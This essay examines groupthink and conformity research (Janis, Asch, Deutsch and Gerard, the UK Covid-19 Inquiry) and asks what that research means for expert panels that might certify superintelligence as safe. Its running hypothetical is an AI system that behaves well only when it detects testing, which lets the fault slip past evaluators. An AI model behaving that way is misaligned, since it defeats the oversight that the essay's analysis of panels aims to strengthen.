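# Groupthink, Conformity and Silenced Dissent on Expert Panels

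## What dissent is worth on a panel, and how it goes missing

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government, regulator, company or journal asks for a joint answer to a question. Panels advise on whether a drug should go on sale, whether a bridge is sound and, lately, whether an AI system is safe. People trust them because several informed members look at the matter separately and then compare what they found, so one may catch what another missed. That advantage depends on members reporting what they saw. Psychologists, and later economists, have spent decades studying how panels lose it when members withhold their doubts or never form any.

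One recent proposal would make a great deal depend on such a judgement. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It had more than 800 signatories at launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and 134,015 by mid-2026, according to the institute. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the development will be done safely and the result kept under control. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full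 wording and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Somebody would have to announce that the consensus exists, and the signatories did not say who. Critics objected to this part of the text early. The blogger thezvi recorded one exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the "until proven safe" clause because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it, and the signatory Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the Statement was never a detailed policy proposal. That is a fair reply for a petition, but anyone who drafts a law or a treaty would still face the problem.

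The drafters have so far mostly left open who would judge whether a consensus exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, answer the Statement with a draft treaty. They list an "established consensus" about methods for aligning superintelligence among the possible conditions for lifting the treaty's limits, but write that the exact details remain open to debate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval the states would need before relaxing any limit. He expects that companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and that others might work equally hard to keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. In the United States, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and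 Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence and set up a federal AI department with a new scientific and technical advisory board (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a candidate from inside the field, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

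Any panel asked to assess the risks of AI will start from disagreement. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, describes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If a panel reports that these disputes are over, its readers will want to know how far to trust that report.

### Consensus and dissent

A scientific field has reached consensus when the great majority of its specialists have examined the evidence and hold the same conclusion for reasons they would defend. On a panel, consensus means that no member objects to the panel's conclusion. The Statement's condition concerns consensus in the field, but a panel can only reach agreement among its own members and offer that as a sign that the field agrees.

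Here, dissent means a panel member's verdict (such as "not safe"), or a fact or reason for a verdict, that goes against where the panel is heading. A member may vote with everyone else while knowing a fact that would have changed the others' minds, and that fact counts as dissent even if the member has not seen what it implies. Dissent is silenced when a member holds it but does not voice it because speaking seems risky or pointless. Dissenters can be wrong, and the calculation below allows for many mistaken doubts.

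### Four points of loss

Suppose a government asks ten specialists whether a new AI system is safe to release. The system has one serious fault: it behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. The panel can lose sight of this fault at four points.

At the first stage, no one forms a doubt. The developer prepared the evidence and ran every test under conditions the system could recognise. Ten honest people read the same file and find nothing wrong. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the philosophers Dietrich and List argue that members of many expert panels likewise judge a shared body of evidence rather than the world itself, so their votes are not independent checks on the truth. Social pressure can also act this early. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a desire for agreement that overrides realistic appraisal, may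 stop a member from looking for faults.

At the second point, a member has a doubt but does not voice it. An engineer on the panel has seen an earlier version of the system behave differently in her own laboratory. Two eminent colleagues have already called the test results impressive, and the developer funds part of her research, so she does not mention what she saw.

Even if she speaks, the panel may not weigh what she says. She mentions her observation late in the afternoon, the chair thanks her, and the next speaker goes back to the benchmark scores that everybody has read. No one asks how many runs she saw or whether she could repeat them.

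The fourth loss occurs when the report is written. The panel argues about her observation for an hour, and eight of the ten members decide, perhaps with good reason, that it was probably an artefact of her set-up. The report then reads "the panel concluded that the system is safe", and the minister who receives it cannot tell that two members disagreed, or why. Whether those two may publish a minority statement depends on the panel's rules.

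The minister reads the same sentence in all four cases, but the remedies have little in common. A secret ballot cannot reveal a doubt that nobody had, and the right to publish a minority statement does little to help an engineer who was afraid to speak in the meeting.

### What unanimity is worth

A small calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that each of the ten members judges the system without influence from the others. If the system is unsafe, each member notices a fault with probability 0.4. If it is safe, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. These figures are illustrative. With them, a specialist is more likely to miss a real fault than to find it, which is plausible for a new kind of system.

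We need to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, applies this ratio to the combined testimony of several witnesses. Here, the evidence is that all ten members declare the system safe.

Suppose that everyone on a ten-member panel who has a doubt voices it. If the system is unsafe, each member misses the fault with probability 0.6, so all ten miss it with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If the system is safe, each member has no false alarm with probability 0.9, so all ten have none with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. A unanimous "safe" is therefore about 58 times more likely for a safe system than for an unsafe one, and a reader who began with even odds should now be 98% confident that the system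 is safe. But even a candid panel will be unanimous about a safe system only about a third of the time, so some dissent is normal when members report honestly.

If members have the same doubts but voice them only a quarter of the time, the chance that a given member objects aloud drops from 0.4 to 0.1 for an unsafe system and from 0.1 to 0.025 for a safe one. The chance that none of the ten members objects rises to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, for an unsafe system and to 0.975¹⁰, or 0.776, for a safe one. Silence is now only 2.2 times as likely when the system is safe as when it is unsafe, so it moves even odds of safety only to 69%. A sceptic who initially gave the system a 10% chance of being safe would raise that to 87% if the candid panel voiced no objections, but only to 20% if the guarded panel voiced none.

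| Chance that a member with a doubt voices it | Unanimous "safe" if the system is safe | Unanimous "safe" if it is unsafe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.349 | 0.006 | 58 |
| 75% | 0.459 | 0.028 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.599 | 0.107 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 0.776 | 0.349 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the loss occurs while members are withholding only a small share of their doubts. If they hold back one doubt in four, the ratio falls from 58 to 16. If they voice only one in four, ten members give about as much assurance as two candid ones, and it would take 51 such members to match ten candid ones.

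When panel members guard what they say, an objection loses less of its value as evidence than silence does. A nine-to-one split among ten candid members still favours "safe" by a ratio of 9.6, so it should reassure a sponsor more than unanimity on the guarded panel. On the guarded panel, a single objection is enough to tip the balance to about two to one in favour of "unsafe".

The fourth loss occurs in the report and can also be large. If everyone speaks but the panel decides by majority and publishes only the outcome, an approval tells the reader only that at most four of the ten members objected. That happens 99.8% of the time with a safe system and 63% of the time with an unsafe one, so approval is only 1.6 times as likely for a safe system. The ratio is this low because the members lack what the literature on voting calls competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*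 traces that literature to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majority voting on a yes-or-no question does well in large groups if voters are independent and competent, which in the simplest version means right more often than wrong. The panel's members are right about unsafe systems only 40% of the time, so adding more of them would make the majority worse at judging the systems that matter. Publishing the number of objections would preserve information that is mostly lost when the panel reports only the majority verdict.

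Independence is the shakier assumption. If there is a 5% chance that an unsafe system's fault is missing from the shared file, so that all ten members react as they would to a safe system, the candid panel's ratio drops from 58 to 15. Adding members who read the same file can never raise it above 20. A sponsor can't fix this just by choosing better experts. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. This happens on a technical panel because the training and evidence that make members competent also give them the same blind spots.

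Even a small chance of a shared failure can make unanimous witnesses less convincing. *Too good to be true* (2016) calculates that if just one police line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick the same person are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Past a certain point, further agreement mostly raises the suspicion that the procedure was flawed. The paper applies the same reasoning to an ancient judicial procedure and finds that excluding unanimous decisions substantially reduces the risk of a false conviction.

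The same is true of a panel. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something, perhaps a remark from the sponsor, has persuaded every member to approve the system regardless of what they think, and that the members are otherwise candid. A unanimous "safe" is then strongest as evidence from a panel of 12, where the likelihood ratio is about 24. The ratio falls to 13 for 20 members and to only 1.5 for 50, because 50 candid people would almost never all approve even a safe system.

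The model makes two further simplifications, which err in opposite directions. It counts only verdicts, but the reasons behind them can be much stronger evidence. Two members who independently describe the same obscure fault support each other far more than two bare votes of "not safe" would, much as two independent witnesses do when they tell the same unlikely story. The model also assumes that members keep quiet about sound and mistaken doubts equally often, whereas good discussion should remove more of the mistaken ones. If discussion removed three quarters of the false alarms and none of the sound doubts, the ratio for a unanimous "safe" would rise to 128.

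An outside reader cannot tell from agreement alone whether a panel's members were persuaded or kept quiet. When the system is safe, members voice objections at the same rate, 2.5% each, on a panel that has talked them out of mistaken doubts and on a guarded panel that has taught them to keep quiet. Yet unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 128 on the first panel and 2.2 on the second. A guarded panel facing an unsafe system is even harder to detect, because each member objects with probability 0.1, the same as on a candid panel facing a safe system. Those two panels would produce the same spread of votes over any number of meetings. To tell persuasion from silence, a reader needs some record of what each member thought before hearing the others.

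## Groupthink: Janis's theory and the evidence for it

Irving Janis's theory of groupthink is the best-known account of how capable people agree on a bad decision without weighing it. The writer William H. Whyte Jr. coined the word in 1952, according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*. Janis, a Yale psychologist, developed the theory in a 1971 magazine article and a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He got the idea from reading about the Bay of Pigs, the disastrous 1961 landing in Cuba by exiles whom the CIA had organised. He wanted to know why President Kennedy and his clever advisers had accepted what he called a "stupid, patchwork plan" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*).

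In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article, Janis wrote that the danger lies in cohesive groups, meaning those whose members like each other and value belonging. Their desire for agreement can grow strong enough to crowd out judgement.

### The causal chain

Janis's 1982 version of the theory is a chain of causes that starts with conditions he called antecedents. He thought cohesion was the most important. Groupthink occurs only in groups that are at least moderately close-knit, though many such groups escape it. Faults in how an organisation runs the group raise the risk: the group works in isolation from outside experts, the leader makes his preference known, no routine requires members to go through the options methodically, and the members share a background and an outlook. Stress raises it too. Members may face an outside threat and see little hope of a better plan than the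 leader's, or they may have lost confidence because of recent failures, a task that seems too hard, or options that all seem wrong.

These conditions produce a drive for agreement, which shows itself in eight symptoms.

| Symptom | Meaning | An example from Janis |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members feel that nothing very bad can happen to the group | Kennedy's advisers went on believing that they could hide the American role in the invasion after news of it had begun to leak |
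| Collective rationalisation | Members help each other explain warnings away | The naval command at Pearl Harbor reasoned that Japan would never risk a war it was sure to lose |
| Belief in the group's morality | Members assume that what the group does must be right | President Johnson's advisers averaged civilian deaths into a score for each bombing target in Vietnam |
| Stereotyped opponents | Members think the other side too wicked, weak or stupid to take seriously | Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force on the ground |
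| Pressure on dissenters | Members lean on anyone who voices a doubt | Johnson greeted one doubter as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Members keep their doubts quiet and play them down, even to themselves | Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, attacked the invasion plan in a memorandum but hardly spoke against it in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for agreement | Kennedy and his two most senior ministers held very different assumptions about the plan and did not compare them |
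| Mindguards | Members appoint themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information | Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

Four of these symptoms (invulnerability, rationalisation, morality and stereotypes) keep doubts from forming. The others keep members from voicing their doubts, or keep those doubts from reaching the people who decide. Janis emphasised the doubts that never form. He accepted that people who feel secure in a group are less likely to stay silent for fear of punishment. But he thought that closeness creates an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, so that members come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes.

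The symptoms lead to seven defects in the group's decision-making. The group considers few alternatives and does not work out all its objectives. It does not examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, attends mostly to what supports the plan, and prepares no fallback. These defects make a bad outcome likely.

### The two Cuban decisions

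In October 1962, eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Janis wrote that the membership of the group he turned to "was essentially the same" as that of the Bay of Pigs group. Janis judged that this time the advisers weighed their options well. They settled on a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without war.

The comparison is the best argument in Janis's work, because neither talent nor character can explain a difference between two decisions by the same people. Kennedy had changed the way he ran the discussion. Before the Bay of Pigs, he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it, instead of asking whether anyone else shared it. At the most important meeting, he went round the table for votes but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. The comparison also raises a problem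 for the theory. If the group was much the same, it was presumably about as cohesive in 1962 as in 1961, so cohesion cannot explain the difference.

Janis drew nine remedies from the missile crisis and from the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, which he also counted as a success:

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critic and accepts criticism of his own views.
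2. Whoever commissions the group keeps quiet at the start about the answer they would prefer.
3. The organisation sets several groups, under different leaders, to work on the same question.
4. Members talk the matter over with trusted colleagues outside the group and report what they hear.
5. Outside experts attend in turn and challenge the core members.
6. At least one member at each meeting plays devil's advocate against the majority's position.
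7. Where there is a rival, the group spends a long session on warning signs and on what the rival may intend.
8. The group splits now and then into subgroups under separate chairs, which then compare results.
9. After reaching a provisional consensus, the group meets once more to air every remaining doubt.

Janis admitted that open criticism can delay a decision in an emergency, hurt people and set members against their leader, and that involving more outsiders leads to more leaks. He also cautioned that his remedies were hypothetical, since he had inferred them from two decisions that went well.

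The missile crisis may be a less clear example of a vigilant group than Janis thought. The psychologist Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989 and concluded that the advisers had quickly agreed that the United States must respond with military force, hardly examining whether it should, and only then carefully debated what kind of force to use. He classed the quick decision as groupthink.

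### Testing the links

Much of the evidence on Janis's model comes through three reviews. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, knew of no study that had fully tested the model or fully supported it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical studies and 11 laboratory studies. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in all, about one a year despite the theory's fame. According to Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, experimenters typically put three to six people, usually students, in a room for 20 to 40 minutes to make an invented decision, recorded the discussion and handed out questionnaires.

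These studies give little support to Janis's view that cohesion contributes to groupthink. Matie Flowers compared groups of friends with groups of strangers in 1977 and found no effect of cohesion. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of groups without cohesion held back more of what they knew, the reverse of Janis's prediction, and two later teams of experimenters also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Their data did suggest some harm in large groups whose cohesion rests on personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

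The historical cases give cohesion little more support. All the decisions that McCauley examined, good and bad, came from cohesive groups, so cohesion could not distinguish between them. Bertram Raven studied the circle around President Nixon that covered up the Watergate burglary, and concluded that the men were loyal to Nixon but did not much like each other. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve men when only five made the decisions, and that those five got on well enough at the time. That may be right, but cohesion is hard to test as an antecedent if it depends on whom the analyst counts as part of the group.

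Marlene Turner and colleagues offered the best defence of cohesion as a cause of groupthink in 1992. They argued that most experimenters had never got their participants to see themselves as a group. So they gave some groups a name and had them discuss what they had in common, and warned some that trainers would show a video of the meeting in classes if the group did poorly. Groups with both the label and the threat decided badly, as Janis would expect, but groups with neither did equally badly, contrary to his theory. In a further experiment, threatened groups did better when they had an excuse for failure in advance, which suggests that members were protecting the group's image.

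The leader's style has a larger and more consistent effect. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion, and the groups with pressing leaders came up with fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Three later laboratory studies had similar results, and a fourth was mixed. Aldag and Fuller object that this is nearly true by definition, since a group whose leader shuts down options will consider few of them. The objection is fair for counts of alternatives, but it does not account for Leana's finding that groups tended to accept a directive leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less than other groups agreed with theirs. A chair who pushes for a solution can therefore get a unanimous vote that the members do not believe in.

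Support for the other antecedents is thin. Only one laboratory study up to 1998 tested isolation from outsiders. The isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions but, contrary to the theory, they consulted experts more often. Three of four studies gave some support to the idea that poor procedures do harm. The jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking also fits this idea, since it met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but worked through the evidence methodically and showed none of the symptoms. Threat rarely made any difference in the laboratory.

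Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink do not form a coherent set. When Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari gave 197 people a questionnaire on all eight, the answers fell into four clusters. A commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, does worse, with reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.46 on its scales for the separate symptoms. Researchers usually want a reliability of about 0.7, and 1 means that the items on a scale agree perfectly.

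The link between defects and bad outcomes has better evidence. Janis, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, and found that the more defects a decision had, the worse it turned out for American interests and for peace. But almost any theory of decision-making predicts that careless decisions turn out worse. Janis's distinctive claim is that close-knit groups under pressure make careless decisions, and Turner and Pratkanis found few experiments in which groupthink conditions produced poor decisions.

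The largest single test of the theory came in 2000, when Won-Woo Park put 64 groups of four students through a 50-minute role play and checked 23 of the relationships it predicts. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) reports that two came out as predicted and seven came out significantly the other way. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests at the usual threshold, so Park's groups were responding to something, though mostly not in the direction Janis expected. The students' decisions had no real consequences, whereas Janis wrote about people deciding on war. Experiments like this therefore cannot show that he was wrong about a cabinet in a crisis, but they do show that the causal chain he proposed does not hold for groups in general.

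### Cases chosen because they failed

Janis began with fiascos and looked for what they had in common. Aldag and Fuller raise two objections to this method. People who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the process was bad, so an analyst who searches the record of a disaster for symptoms of groupthink will probably find some. An analyst who looks only at failures also cannot tell what causes failure. If members of nearly every committee keep some doubts to themselves, self-censorship will turn up in nearly every disaster without explaining any of them.

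Studies of the space shuttle Challenger show how much freedom analysts have in deciding whether a case fits groupthink. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements in the presidential commission's report on the accident as evidence for or against some element of groupthink. Statements in favour outnumbered the others two to one, and their share rose in the last 24 hours before the launch. But a group that is about to decide will converge whether or not anything is wrong with it, and none of the statements concerned cohesion. The two analysts admitted that they had no comparison group and that their results might fit any theory of poor decision-making. Moorhead and two colleagues found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the same report. Maier judged in 2002 that two of the conditions for groupthink did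 not fit and that Challenger was not a case of it. Rose lists Maier's study among 17 such case studies, yet writes that every one of them found evidence of groupthink.

The events on the eve of the launch favour Maier's view. Engineers at the company that built the booster rockets argued that it was too cold to launch, and managers overruled them without giving their doubts enough weight. Groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts for the sake of harmony, describes the engineers poorly, though it may describe some of the managers.

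Defenders of the theory reply that Janis included two successes for comparison, although he picked them because they were successes. Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a better test in 1992. For each of ten decisions, they ranked a standard set of statements about group behaviour by how well each fitted historians' accounts, then compared the result with a ranking typical of groupthink. They reproduced Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. The failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages from Iran did not match the groupthink ranking, so the method did not classify every failure as groupthink. However, the historians knew how each decision had turned out when they wrote their accounts, which may have influenced them.

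In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron accepted that Janis's special conditions have little support, but argued that the symptoms occur without them. He held that self-censorship, an illusion of consensus and pressure on dissenters are common in ordinary groups that are neither especially close nor under threat. He considered it enough that members identify with the group, that the group has a visible norm on the matter, and that members doubt their ability to judge it alone. Baron's argument fits the failed searches for a cohesion effect better than anything in Janis does. It also makes the selection problem worse, because the more common the symptoms are, the less an investigator learns by finding them in the record of a disaster.

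### What survives

Much of the disagreement about groupthink comes from people using the word in different senses. In the strict sense, which Janis held to, groupthink is the whole syndrome. He wrote in 1989 that a few symptoms are not enough and that an analyst must find "practically all the symptoms", along with the antecedents and the defects. In the loose sense, groupthink is any agreement that a group reaches too early because its members want to agree. Aldag notes a third, circular use, in which groupthink is whatever went on in a group before something went wrong.

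The strict theory has failed its tests. A milder version, in which groupthink gets stronger as more of the antecedents are present, had no published support either when Turner and Pratkanis reviewed it. Reviewers disagree about what to do next. Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory, Turner and Pratkanis wanted to rebuild it around members' wish to protect a shared identity, and Aldag would drop it. The loose sense of groupthink is easy to defend, but Janis did not discover it. In 1932 Richard Schanck described how members who disagree with a group each assume they are alone and so say nothing, and Solomon Asch ran his conformity experiments in the 1950s. Calling a decision groupthink in the loose sense means that people agreed too soon, but doesn't explain why.

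### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The most prominent recent finding of groupthink in expert advice comes from Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by Baroness Hallett. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), which covers the years of planning before the pandemic, concluded that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received. Nine witnesses and one professional institute had blamed groupthink at least in part, among them the former prime minister David Cameron and the Chief Medical Officer for England, Chris Whitty. Two witnesses rejected the idea outright: Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the inquiry's own expert on public health structures.

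Hallett defines groupthink as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. This is the loose sense of the word, and she concedes that on its own it is "simply a description of an outcome". She best documents the defects at the end of Janis's causal chain. Officials and governments agreed that the country was well prepared, that planning for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and, in effect, that nobody needed to study measures such as lockdowns beforehand. All three views were wrong. The national public health agency had planned for a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection and had never discussed a mass response.

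She also documents several antecedents of groupthink. The health department gave the expert committees narrow commissions. Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses, told her that its members had "no expectation or explicit encouragement to consider issues beyond the specific commissions". Wendy Barclay, another member, said tasks from officials filled the agenda. Biomedical scientists gave most of the advice, and economists and social scientists had no comparable place. There was also something like an illusion of invulnerability. A 2018 government strategy described the country's capabilities as "world-leading", and a year later an international index ranked it second in the world. This reassurance came partly from outside, rather than from members bolstering each other's morale.

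Hallett names groupthink but does not show the process Janis described. In the passages where she finds it, she describes no adviser suppressing a doubt, no colleague pressuring a dissenter, and nobody keeping bad news from a minister. Her summary says that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, but the evidence for this is about the narrow questions they were asked. She also does not show that the people involved, who were spread across several departments and four governments, were a close-knit group. They were not in a crisis either, and Whitty complained that between emergencies scientists have to "elbow" their way in to be heard at all.

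She leaves the cause open, writing that either no one had thought about these issues or no one could get enough other people to think and act. Before choosing a remedy, a government would need to know whether nobody had formed a doubt or whether someone had and nobody weighed it.

Some critics had already objected to the word. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser, used it 15 times in seven hours of evidence to members of parliament in 2021, and The BMJ's *Why “groupthink” detracts from an explanation of the organisational failures* (2021) asked whether the concept obscures the real reasons for the government's failures. The concern is reasonable, because someone decides to give a commission a narrow scope, and "groupthink" can make that decision sound like a mood everyone shared. Hallett guards against this by mainly blaming the leaders of the responsible organisations.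 Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, admitted he had been part of the groupthink, which according to The Independent led to a "narrowness of thinking" that limited planning to influenza.

The inquiry's remedies fit what Hallett documented. She recommends red teams (groups from outside government that try to find the faults in a plan) and wants ministers to ask advisers to "tell me about the debate". The inquiry's second report proposed open recruitment of experts to the government's emergency science committee, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). These remedies address isolation and sameness but would do little for advisers who were afraid to speak, and Hallett had not shown that any were afraid.

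### A panel of strangers

Experts on an AI safety panel may know each other slightly or not at all. Strangers in the laboratory held back at least as much as friends did, so we cannot rely on low cohesion to protect such a panel from groupthink, contrary to what Janis's view of cohesion implies. By Janis's own reasoning, people who do not yet feel accepted have more reason to fear what the others will think of them. His remedies against too much loyalty may therefore miss the main danger on a new panel, which is that members will be cautious because they have not worked out what they can safely say.

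The laboratory studies are weak evidence about a war cabinet but somewhat better evidence about expert panels, because a panel of strangers with one task and little time is more like Leana's student groups than Kennedy's advisers. However, the students had no expertise, no reputation at stake and no sponsor, so only the direction of the findings is likely to carry over, and the size of the effects on expert panels is unknown.

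The finding about leaders is the one to rely on most. On an AI panel, a minister who has already announced a release date can signal the expected answer as clearly as the chair can. So can a developer whose staff present the evidence and then stay to answer questions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, CIA officials had the last word on every doubt. A panel can avoid this by hearing from the developer and then deliberating without the developer's staff.

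The wording of the commission also matters, though only case evidence supports this. If a government asks only whether a system passed the developer's tests, an engineer who saw an earlier version misbehave in her own laboratory has no opening to report it. The panel could also settle in the first hour that the system will be released, as quickly as the first decision was made in the missile crisis, and then spend weeks on which safeguards to require.

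Making members answerable for their own judgements may help. Marceline Kroon and colleagues found in 1991 that groups whose members expected to account for their decision, especially as individuals, had more trouble agreeing and took fewer risks. Her co-author Paul 't Hart expects this to work when a group is trying to avoid blame, but not when the prospect of a great success carries it away. Some AI experts will be carried away in this way, and nobody has tested whether accountability restrains them.

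An observer sent by the sponsor to check the panel for Janis's symptoms could not see most of them, because they are private feelings. The questionnaires for detecting them are also unreliable.

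## Conformity: going along and being persuaded

Leana's students accepted a directive leader's solution with less conviction than their agreement suggested. They conformed, meaning that they changed what they said to match the group. People also conform because the group has convinced them. In both cases, an observer sees a member come to agree with the group.

### Two kinds of influence

In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named the two cases in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations that bring a person goodwill if he meets them and alienation if he does not. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and it can come from an instrument as well as a person.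 Someone who judges one line longer than another may well change his mind if an instrument he trusts shows the opposite, though the instrument has no expectations for him to meet.

A panel member who calls a system safe to avoid annoying the chair has given way to normative influence. She still has her doubt, and the panel might still hear it if it asked her in another way. Another member calls the system safe because a colleague has shown him that the fault he found came from a mislabelled file. He has learned something, and the panel is better off without his objection.

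Informational influence can also remove a sound doubt when a confident colleague is wrong. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes the normal result of this influence as private acceptance, a real change of opinion, so asking the member again in confidence will not bring the doubt back.

### Asch's lines

In the classic experiment on conformity, people answered a question they could hardly get wrong. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a male student in a classroom with about eight others, who were all working for Asch. The group looked at a line and took turns saying aloud which of three other lines matched it. The student answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

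People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced the unanimous majority gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of the misleading rounds. About a quarter never gave way, and another quarter gave way at least eight times out of twelve. Asch stressed that most answers were still correct.

Two of his variations matter most for a panel. In one, the student arrived "late" and wrote his answers down while the others went on speaking aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate, and nobody repeated the majority's most extreme mistakes. Only 14 students took part, and all but one assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so the answers were not fully private.

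In the other variation, the student had an ally. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported that one person who gave correct answers cut the student's errors to a quarter of their usual rate. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the lone dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. The size of the majority mattered much less than its unanimity. One opponent produced 3.6% errors, two produced 13.6% and three produced 31.8%, but a majority of fifteen had no more effect than a majority of three. If the ally joined the majority after six rounds, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had been alone throughout. If the ally left the room instead, they rose less.

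On a panel, a second doubter therefore matters far more than an extra vote, and a doubter who publicly changes sides may silence others who were relying on him.

Asch interviewed the students afterwards, and their reasons for going along cover both kinds of influence. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others suspected that the majority were "sheep" following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

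Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate going along with others from being persuaded by them. Students who heard three confederates answer face to face made an average of 7.08 errors over 24 misleading rounds. Other students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. They made 5.92 errors on average. Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors, and Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining errors as a sign that people were using the others' answers as evidence. The difference probably understates the effect of anonymity, because many students did not realise that nobody could identify their answers. But it is much smaller than the two-thirds reduction in Asch's small experiment.

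Deutsch and Gerard then promised a third set of students theatre tickets if their group was among the five most accurate of twenty. This more than doubled the average number of errors, from 5.92 to 12.47, although the students still answered by button from behind partitions. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. A panel that has to produce one report together is closer to this set-up than to strangers judging lines with no shared goal. That is a reason to worry about panels that put great weight on working as a team.

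### Later tests, payment and opinions

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the majority on 29% of the misleading rounds, though results ranged from 0% to 60% across experiments. The average was 25% in the studies that copied Asch most closely. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people tend to put the group before the individual. Two British researchers who could not reproduce the effect called Asch's study a "child of its time", but other British teams did find it.

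Bond and Smith also compared experiments in which the majority heard the participant's answer with those in which only the experimenter did, and found no significant difference in conformity. Only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Together with Deutsch and Gerard's result, though, it suggests that a secret ballot held after everyone has spoken will recover only some of the doubts that members didn't voice, because hearing the others may have changed some members' minds.

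*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) replicated Asch's experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus, each placed in a room with five confederates. With no reward for accuracy, participants gave the majority's wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. Among those who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate was 25%.

Earlier studies disagree about how payment affects conformity. In Franzen and Mader's account, Robert Baron and colleagues found in 1996 that a reward for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. An online trivia experiment with 391 people found that payment moved them towards the most popular answer. These results make sense if people who badly want to be right rely on others when they cannot judge for themselves. Judging whether an AI system is safe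 is hard, so telling a panel how much depends on its answer could make its members defer more.

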